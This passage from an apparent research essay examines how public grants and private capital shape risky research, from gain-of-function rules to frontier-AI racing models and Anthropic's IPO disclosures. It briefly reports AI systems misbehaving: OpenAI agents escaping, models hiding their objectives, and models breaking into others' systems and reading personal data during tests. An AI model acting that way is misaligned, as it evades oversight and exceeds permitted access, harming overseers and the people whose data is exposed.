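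The trial had NIH grants, but it also had ties to a private company. James Wilson, who sponsored the trial and directed the university's gene-therapy institute, had founded Genovo, which paid for about a fifth of the institute's budget in return for rights to the institute's discoveries. When another company bought Genovo in 2000, Wilson's stake was reportedly worth $13.5 million and the university's $1.4 million. The consent form told patients that Wilson and the university had a financial interest in the trial's success.

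According to CHISE's *Jesse Gelsinger*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials, found that the researchers had treated Gelsinger although his ammonia level was too high under the trial's rules. It also found that they had not reported serious side effects in two earlier patients, and that the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after a similar treatment. The university disputed the findings.

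Gelsinger's family sued in September 2000 and settled within about two months for an undisclosed sum. In 2005 the university agreed to pay the federal government $517,496 over alleged false statements and claims, and Children's National Medical Center in Washington agreed to pay $514,622, according to Relias Media's *Settlement reached in Gelsinger death*. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Penn Pays to Settle Civil Suit in Gelsinger Case* reports that neither the university nor the researchers admitted the allegations. Together, the two payments were less than a tenth of the reported value of Wilson's shares.

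The shares gave Wilson a reason to want the trial to continue, but nobody has proved that they caused the failures. He also had a reputation to protect. Steinbrook writes in an Oxford textbook chapter on the case that Wilson was widely considered one of the world's leading researchers in the field. Other researchers had been just as slow to report problems. After Gelsinger's death, NIH asked for reports of serious illnesses and deaths in trials that used similar viruses, and it learned of 691. The rules attached to public grants required researchers to report these promptly, but they had done so for only 39, and NIH had done little to enforce the requirement.

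The FDA suspended the institute's trials in January 2000. It could have done the same even if investors had paid for everything, because American law requires anyone who tests an experimental drug on people to have the agency's permission. No agency has that kind of authority over most laboratory experiments with germs.

### Rules that come with the grant

The government instead relies heavily on conditions attached to research grants. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The estimate comes from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, whose staff also wrote *Characterizing the Private Sector in US Human Pathogen Research*. Some of the companies doing this research take federal money, so the share outside the grant rules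 is probably less than a quarter.

| | What it covers | Laboratories with no federal money |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent law, 2002 | Possession of listed germs and toxins | Covered |
| NIH Guidelines, 1976 | Genetically altered organisms and synthetic DNA | Voluntary |
| Federal policy of 2024 | Research that could make pathogens more dangerous | Not covered |
| Federal policy of July 2026 | A broader range of such research | "Strongly encouraged" to follow it |
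| DNA-ordering policy of November 2026 | Purchases of synthetic DNA and the machines that make it | Not covered |

Congress can regulate everyone, including those without federal grants, as it did in the select agent law. Anyone who keeps a listed germ must register and have a safety plan, and 226 organisations had registered by 2023. But ordinary seasonal flu is not on the list, so a company with no federal money could try to make it more contagious without asking any federal agency, though general workplace-safety law and some local rules would still apply.

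The NIH Guidelines require a committee at each institution to review certain experiments. They apply more broadly than a typical grant condition, because an institution that accepts NIH money must follow them even in projects funded by others. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would also cover unaltered germs that cause human disease. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would still leave compliance voluntary at institutions with no NIH funding.

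The 2024 policy divided the most worrying experiments into two categories. The first was research that used listed agents and could be misused. The second, often called gain-of-function research, involved pathogens "with enhanced pandemic potential", meaning germs capable of spreading uncontrollably that researchers had made more contagious, more harmful or better at evading immunity. The university, the funding agency and the agency's parent department all had to review proposals in the second category, but only if the money was federal.

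The Center for Health Security (2023), a research group at Johns Hopkins University, had advised the government while it was preparing the policy. The center warned that covering institutions without federal funding would require finding a legal basis and then writing formal regulations. This is slower than adding a condition to a grant, which a funder can do on its own authority.

### The 2025 order and private laboratories

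The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), an order to replace the policy within 120 days and suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Section 5 gave officials 180 days to develop a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" research without federal money, and to propose legislation wherever the government lacked the necessary powers.

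The replacement came out in July 2026, more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could do serious harm by producing any of seven results, such as making a germ more contagious or reviving an extinct one. A new independent body reviews borderline proposals, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years. According to a footnote, stopping such research everywhere in the United States would require new legislation. The deadline in section 5 had passed the previous November, but the policy still listed privately funded research as something a working group "will" explore.

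A university with federal grants must now report privately funded work of this kind to its main federal funder every year. An institution with no federal money does not have to, though ignoring the policy may make it harder to get federal money later. That risk matters to a young company that hopes for a government contract, but not to one that expects to rely on venture capital.

The White House took the same approach to synthetic DNA, which a malicious buyer could use to build a virus. Under a policy of 5 November 2026, federally funded researchers may buy only from suppliers that check both orders and customers. The rule takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for these checks and can undercut suppliers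 that do. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole market, and bills in both houses of Congress would require checks more widely.

Grant conditions can also stop too much research. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that the suspension that began in 2025 halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, as saying that the new policy could prove too loose or too tight. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the United States should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

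### Who pays for the riskiest experiments

Governments paid for many of the experiments that alarmed people, so the gap for private laboratories matters less than it would if investors paid for most of the dangerous work. The Soviet biological weapons program was entirely state-funded. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it. NIH also funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, where researchers put parts of eight other coronaviruses into a bat virus and showed that the result could infect human cells.

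Investors have little to gain from a more contagious flu virus, because hardly anyone would buy it. A vaccine company might create a resistant strain to test its product, but it would normally choose a safer test if one worked as well. Governments and universities want to know how a pandemic could begin, and that knowledge has no obvious market price. Rules attached to public grants therefore cover much of the most dangerous research, but they don't apply to some laboratories.

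The grant rules' greater weakness may be that funders have judged their own projects. From 2014 to 2017 the government paused funding for certain experiments on flu and coronaviruses, and afterwards it required a special review. NIH reportedly decided that neither the pause nor the review applied to the Wuhan work. Critics disagreed, while others argued that the altered virus was no more transmissible than the original, which could already infect human cells. The health department, NIH's parent, did not publish its reviewers' assessments, and its web page listing approved projects went offline. In January 2026 Congress's auditor, the GAO, urged the department in *High Risk Research* to share more about how it assesses and reduces the risks.

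The July 2026 policy gives the reviews to a single body whose members must have no conflicts of interest, and requires a public report each year. But the funding agencies set up that body, and it can only make recommendations to them.

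## Private capital and the speed of frontier AI

Investors fund most of the work on the most capable AI models, whereas they have little reason to fund work on a more contagious flu virus. Critics often argue that investors' money makes AI companies race each other and neglect safety. Good evidence supports parts of this argument, but no study has tested all of it. It is also unclear whether state money would slow the work down, because the American government has pushed AI companies both to speed up and to slow down.

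### The amounts

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, completed a funding round in March 2026 that valued it at $852 billion. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). In November, OpenAI raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

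Established companies spend even more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026. That is about six times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation.

Federal budgets for AI research are far smaller than private investment. In 2021 a national commission recommended raising federal spending on non-defence AI research to $16 billion a year by 2025. Actual spending reached about a fifth of that, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington research institute CSIS.

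| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Federal non-defence AI research, fiscal year 2025 | About $3.3 billion |
| American private investment in AI, 2024 | More than $109 billion |
| OpenAI's funding round of March 2026 | $122 billion |
| OpenAI's chip and data centre commitments, July 2026 | More than $665 billion |
| Planned capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $720 to $740 billion |

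In the third quarter of 2026, the four technology companies spent as much as that federal budget about every day and a half. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the companies' data centres serve paying customers as well as researchers, and the federal figure leaves out military work. But no plausible correction would make the two amounts similar.

### From funding rounds to faster releases

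Some argue that investors speed up the race. Investors value an AI company highly because they expect it to lead the industry, and the company uses their money to buy compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them). It has to sign contracts for compute years in advance, so it needs more revenue to pay for them. Better models bring in revenue, so the company releases them as quickly as it can.

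The evidence that capital buys compute is strong. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) lists compute, distribution and capital as the three things the company needs to meet demand. Some of the money returns to the investors who supplied it, since OpenAI buys chips from Nvidia and rents computers from Amazon.

OpenAI also needs more revenue. It was earning about $50 billion a year by the end of September 2026, so its $665 billion of commitments equalled roughly 13 years of revenue at that rate. In February, Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) had put OpenAI's long-term obligations at more than $1.4 trillion, though the two figures may not count the same things. Either way, OpenAI can meet its commitments only if sales grow very fast or investors keep funding it.

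OpenAI is a recent example of the link between revenue and new models. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that growth had slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up after the company released GPT-5.6 Sol in June. He also credited the company's coding tools and an application for office work, so the new model may explain only part of the recovery.

It is harder to show that valuations depend on being ahead of rivals. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Its revenue had grown by 77 per cent in a year, while its rival Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown more than twelvefold. Investors may have valued OpenAI lower because it was falling behind, but they could equally have been worried about its costs.

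One contract ties money directly to technical progress. According to Bloomberg, $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. This resembles the staged payments that venture capitalists make, and it gives OpenAI a reason to hurry, although OpenAI could also meet the condition by going public.

Pressure for revenue can also slow research, because a company that needs money this year may use more of its chips to serve customers and fewer to train its next model. Outside investors cannot fully explain the speed of frontier AI, since Google and Meta also compete hard while drawing on large advertising profits. Like a government ministry, a company with that much cash can keep paying for a disappointing project, although its shareholders can object. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under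 scrutiny*, reports that investors are watching for returns on capital spending that has nearly tripled in two years.

### A model with three racing labs

Formal models of AI races go back to a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, teams can skimp on safety to finish first, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. Taking more care raises a team's risk of losing, so teams take less care than they would without rivals.

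In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much faster rival labs go than they would under a shared rule. Gan imagines three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of new AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's compute doubles every six months. The lab always puts 5 per cent of it into safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between serving customers and making its models more capable.

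More capable models are more dangerous, but knowledge from safety research builds up over time and reduces the danger. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, though it also spends longer at that level. In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge reduces risk more than the extra time adds to it, so delay makes everyone safer.

Labs hurry anyway for two reasons. A catastrophe at one lab would ruin all three, but a lab that adds to the danger considers only its own third of the harm. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The labs are also competing for a commercial prize, and a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning it instead of one in three.

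To compare these motives, Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative danger, *H*, before a lab will accept it. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>, and a reduction of 1 per cent means that *H* falls by 0.01. Three labs under a common rule accept any month of delay that reduces the danger by at least the monthly discount rate, *r*, which Gan sets at 0.25 per cent. If the labs choose separately, each counts only a third of the benefit, so the threshold triples to 0.75 per cent.

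The contest raises the threshold much further. With *N* labs it becomes *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Gan uses 0.075 for *κ* and 0.5 for *π*, so with three labs the contest adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent. A racing lab therefore waits another month only if the delay reduces the danger by about 8.3 per cent, which is 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

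| | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

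Labs race harder when there are more of them, because each bears a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. The threshold is 5 per cent for two labs, 8.3 per cent for three and 10.6 per cent for four. This assumes that adding a lab does not by itself make the industry more dangerous. If every new lab adds danger of its own, each lab may slow down a little, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

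One lab can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, and that drop is about a quarter of what a rule for all three labs would achieve.

These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 75 per cent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tries 25 per cent, and a common rule then reduces the risk to about 4 per cent. If the starting figure is below roughly 12 per cent, no contest in the model is strong enough to make labs put half their compute into research. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for a catastrophe. Those estimates do not assume a rapid takeoff, so they should be lower than Gan's figure, but they suggest the result depends heavily on a pessimistic starting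 point.

The model also does not show that commercial competition causes the race, because Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on research and then worked out how strong the contest had to be to produce that share. The amount of added risk attributed to the contest depends on the order in which factors are removed. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39 per cent.

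The model has no investors, and customers' payments do not affect the labs' choices. But finance could affect at least three of its assumptions. If investors value the leading company far above the others, the prize is bigger. Halving the prize's share of the stakes cuts research from 50 to 8 per cent of compute and the risk from 75 to 49 per cent. Impatient investors would also raise the discount rate. Gan uses 3 per cent a year. At 24 per cent, the racing threshold would rise from 8.3 to 13.5 per cent, and the threshold under a common rule from 0.25 to 2 per cent. Finally, Gan takes the growth of compute as given, but capital pays for that growth. Testing whether investors do speed up a race would require data on real companies.

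### Rivals who watch each other

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies that can change their speed of AI development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If either company's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits permanently.

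Suppose two companies' profits would grow by 30 per cent a year if they raced, and by 20 per cent if they kept pace with safety work, which advances at two-thirds of their top speed. Both would do better by slowing down if racing carried a risk of disaster of more than about 10 per cent a year. Each would still like to get ahead while the other held back, so whether either slows down also depends on how its rival would respond.

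Fudenberg and Koh find that companies always race when the danger is low. At moderate levels of danger, they may race or slow down together, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the danger is high, permanent racing is no longer stable, even without government intervention. This result is much more hopeful than Gan's, largely because the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react to each other. A lower discount rate also makes restraint easier, so patient investors should help.

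Restraint becomes harder if companies can hide progress until they release a product, because a company that cheats can build a long lead before anyone notices. Armstrong and his co-authors found, by contrast, that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's abilities, but their teams made a single choice and could not punish a rival afterwards. Real AI companies can respond to one another, so openness about unreleased models probably helps more than it hurts.

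*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants played a simple version of such a race. In each round, players chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

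Players chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that people who disliked risk would choose safety more often, but the data supported neither prediction.

In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the clearest pattern was that the odds of a player choosing the unsafe option were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times higher if their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also seemed to make players less careful, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, so the paper's title overstates it. Every pair was competing, so the experiment cannot show how people would behave without a race. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the danger in AI races falls on other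 people too.

### The companies' plans to slow down

Leaders of AI companies accept much of this criticism. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the American government to help create ways to pace AI development. They wanted the option to slow down later and did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

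Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that companies must slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, and because OpenAI's escaped agents had shown how badly things could go wrong. He acknowledged that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, limits on progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, soon expressed support for slowing down.

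Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also doubted that the evaluators would be independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the law requires them to. An evaluator at Anthropic would work beside people earning several times as much and might soon apply for a job there.

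Karpf is right that voluntary inspection is weak, but Anthropic's decision to go public is little evidence of whether Amodei is sincere. In Gan's model, even a lab that worried deeply about catastrophe would achieve little if it alone slowed down. Karpf and Amodei agree that companies need outside rules, and disagree mostly about how much the companies should help write them. Other critics worry that such rules would protect established companies from competition.

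On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Each company is to monitor its models for danger, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of AI development.

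Gan concludes that auditing would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before from getting ahead. If auditing led every lab to put 25 per cent of its compute into safety instead of 5, racing labs in the model would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. Adding a common speed rule would lower it to 4 per cent. Audits might still reveal problems in ways the model leaves out.

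In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for a legal limit on the speed of AI development. He proposed legislation on risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with limits on using AI to improve AI. He also admitted a tension in Anthropic's strategy, because a leading company has more influence over how carefully others behave, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

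Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to improve later ones. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent early that day. Investors apparently did not panic at the idea of a short delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

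In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Over the six generations of models he considers, the waits would add up to 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is closer to the one-year delay in Gan's table. Even that one-year delay leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe in the scenario. The actual delay would be shorter if a company could do other useful work while it waited.

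### Whether a government would go slower

The most drastic alternative is a single national project. Judging by Gan's equations, it could either slow development or speed it up. The project would have no domestic rivals and would bear all the danger it created, so its threshold for accepting delay would fall to that of the common rule. But it could also combine the three companies' compute. If it still put half of that into research, the takeoff period would last about 12.5 months instead of 18.

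Foreign competition could bring back the reason to hurry, and Fudenberg and Koh think their model may apply to rivalry between the United States and China. But a central project would probably have more bureaucracy and try fewer ideas at once, as Qian and Xu's theory of state research predicts. One badly run project might well be slower than the best of several companies, even if it had more computers.

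The American government has not funded anything like this. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI for scientific discovery, in an order that compared the program's ambition to the Manhattan Project's. Zhang (2025), in *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, objects that the order makes the state a customer of private companies. The order also contains no new money, and it uses the phrase "subject to available appropriations" six times.

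Public money could pay for safety research, which companies tend to underfund because competitors share the benefits. CSIS gives the example of research into how AI models work internally. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In Gan's model, labs race faster when safety research becomes more productive, but this cancels only about a quarter to a third of the gain.

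Some U.S. politicians have considered government ownership of AI companies. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, and in June 2026 Trump expressed interest in public stakes in leading AI companies. A stake like the one in Intel would give the government a financial interest in the companies' growth, which might make officials less willing to slow them down. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a sudden takeover as unlikely and predicts that the state will demand more information, then a say over releases, and eventually priority access for the military.

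The government can slow an AI company without owning or funding it. In mid-2026 it temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it believed that users could bypass the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions.

China mixes public and private money more thoroughly. Its leading AI developers are mostly private or partly private companies, while the state directs its own enterprises to build computing centres, buys AI services and requires companies to register their models. Officials can use these powers to speed up some work and hold back other work without changing who owns the companies. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has little need to seize these companies and could damage them by trying, because they depend on skilled engineers who might leave.

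Rivalry between states could also keep private spending high. Bego (2026) writes in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* that if investors lose confidence, governments may feel pressure to support the industry for strategic reasons. AI companies that expected such a rescue would have a soft budget constraint and could keep racing after private money became scarce.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 is the best evidence against assuming that a state would be more careful. Anthropic let the government use its Claude models in classified work, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier placing such limits on lawful military work, and Axios reported that Anthropic's contract was at risk. The Pentagon had an argument on its side, since elected governments, not private companies, normally decide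 how to defend a country.

In this dispute, a government customer wanted fewer restrictions on how the military could use AI, and Axios says other customers were asking for fewer restrictions too. The dispute doesn't show that the Pentagon wanted faster research. Anthropic could risk losing the contract partly because it also had money from investors and commercial customers. A laboratory funded entirely by appropriations would have found it much harder to refuse.

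## Whether capital markets restrain frontier AI companies

Anthropic could afford to defy the Pentagon partly because it had investors' money. Investors might also restrain an AI company, since they demand information before they invest, lose money when its products do serious damage, and can refuse to lend. The best test so far is Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November 2026. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and a private sale raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first* (2026).

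### What Anthropic told investors

A company that offers shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus describing the main ways buyers could lose money. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the prospectus's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing and 50,400 in the filing of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company.

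In its SEC filing, Anthropic acknowledged concerns, including among its own staff, that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes more specific warnings. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a model with the wrong aims could corrupt that work. The models have also become better at concealing their objectives, which may make their safety harder to measure.

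Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. One model found a password, gained administrator access and read someone's personal information. The company said it had no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

The law encourages such candour. Buyers who lose money can sue over a misleading prospectus, and American courts have held that a company can mislead people by warning that something might happen when it already has. OpenAI filed preliminary papers in June but has delayed its share sale, so it has not had to publish anything comparable. Primack (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* that Anthropic might even use this transparency as an argument for going public.

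Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic counts harm to other people only where it might become a cost to shareholders. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. The prospectus mentioned people's overreliance on AI once and never mentioned their loss of skills. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harm to everyone else. Some of his examples involve other companies' systems, and Anthropic unsurprisingly left those out. But his proposal suits a public benefit corporation, which must already report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects.

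The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes a different complaint in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He says the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger to sound like a normal business.

Even a blunter warning might not have changed what investors did. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. An investor who believes him still has no financial reason to buy another company's shares instead, because human extinction would make those worthless too. Share prices can reflect only the risk of smaller disasters that would ruin Anthropic but not other investments.

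### Customers and the "race to the top"

Customers can restrain a company by paying more for safe products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI company that sells access to its system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The system cuts the agencies' costs, but when it makes a mistake, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money and reputation. In the model, the cost of mistakes is *b*/*n*<sup>*β*</sup>, where *n* is the amount of safety training data, *b* is how much the agency stands to lose and *β* is how quickly more data reduces the cost. If *β* is 0.5, halving the cost takes four times as much data.

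The AI company first decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each agency over its fee. The agencies can add their own training before they compete for customers. Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, since an agency that makes fewer mistakes can take business from the others.

The AI company may spend too little, however, because it doesn't receive the full benefit. Suppose $3 million of training would save five agencies $1 million each. If the AI company can recover only half of that $5 million through its fees, it gets $2.5 million, which is less than the training costs, so it doesn't do the training. In the model, a legal minimum standard raises safety, but a very strict one could drive the AI company out of the market.

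Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, so the model covers only everyday errors that cost customers money. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from a Washington research institute, expects businesses and governments to demand more safety than consumers do. It also points out that AI companies use their models internally, where no customer is watching. (The head of CNAS is also a trustee of the body that elects most of Anthropic's board.)

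Anthropic bases its strategy on a more ambitious version of the argument, which it calls a "race to the top". It aims to show that a careful company can succeed commercially and to "make safety something on which AI companies compete", as a spokesperson said in Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). Rivals would then have to match its precautions or lose business.

There is some evidence that investor-funded AI companies can restrain themselves. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published theirs within eight months. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from general release because it was so good at finding unknown security flaws. An investor-funded company can therefore give up some sales for safety, though Anthropic released a similar model with extra safeguards in June.

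But rivals may copy a policy even if customers haven't paid for it, and the federal government, a very large customer, punished Anthropic for the limits it set. During the Pentagon dispute, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, but an appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

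Critics also say Anthropic makes the race worse by competing in it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Both sides could be partly right, because a company can improve its rivals' safety policies and also give them another reason to hurry.

### Lawsuits and insurance

Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm to people who are not its customers. OpenAI already faces several wrongful-death suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026).

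Under a 1933 law, people who buy shares in a company's public offering can also sue it if the prospectus left out something important, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover no more than they paid, so Anthropic could owe them at most $81.3 billion. It would probably owe much less, because a company is not liable for losses that the omission did not cause. As in the Boeing case, the money would go to shareholders and not to anyone the technology had hurt.

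A high valuation could make owners more careful, because they have more to lose than the owners of Shavell's judgment-proof firm. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading. If hurrying raised the chance of a ruinous accident by 0.9 percentage points, as in the earlier example, the owners' expected loss would be nearly $16 billion, almost as much as the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz gives as $16.8 billion. Owners who expected hurrying to bring only a few weeks' extra sales would do better to wait. But if being first raised the company's value by 1 per cent, or $17.6 billion, their gain from hurrying would exceed the expected loss.

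Insurers could charge careless companies more, but only if they are willing to cover them. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to check whether its customers are managing it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic accident might exceed what any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

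CNAS recommends that Congress clarify who is liable for AI accidents and support a market for AI insurance. These measures would probably help with accidents of ordinary size. For larger accidents, Congress would face the same choice as it did with nuclear reactors in 1957, when it limited owners' liability and left the public exposed to losses above the limit.

### What a shortage of money would do

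Lenders can act faster than shareholders because a company that misses a payment may lose its assets. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, about 11 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Some contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls, and missing certain obligations could put the company in default on others. But Anthropic was in no immediate trouble. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the share sale and positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

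In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters reported that the Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Nvidia and Amazon invest in AI companies that also buy from them, so they could lose both an investment and a customer if one of those companies got into trouble.

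A shortage of money would slow AI development if it came before companies had signed contracts for new data centres, because they would have fewer chips later. After they have signed, it could make them less careful instead. Suppose a company has revenue of $60 billion a year and owes $50 billion in minimum payments, which leaves $10 billion for everything else, including safety staff. If its revenue falls by 10 per cent, only $4 billion is left. The company has to pay for the chips whether it uses them or not, and if it delayed a new model it would lose sales that it badly needs.

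Cohn and Wardlaw found a similar pattern in other industries, where injuries rose when companies' cash flow fell unexpectedly. A sudden funding shortage would therefore probably weaken safety work first and slow the race only later. It would affect OpenAI and Anthropic more than Google, which can draw on advertising profits.

A slowdown that all the companies agreed on would be easier to afford. Primack mentions a cynical argument that slowing down could reduce Anthropic's spending on computing and so improve its finances.

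### OpenAI's board and its investors

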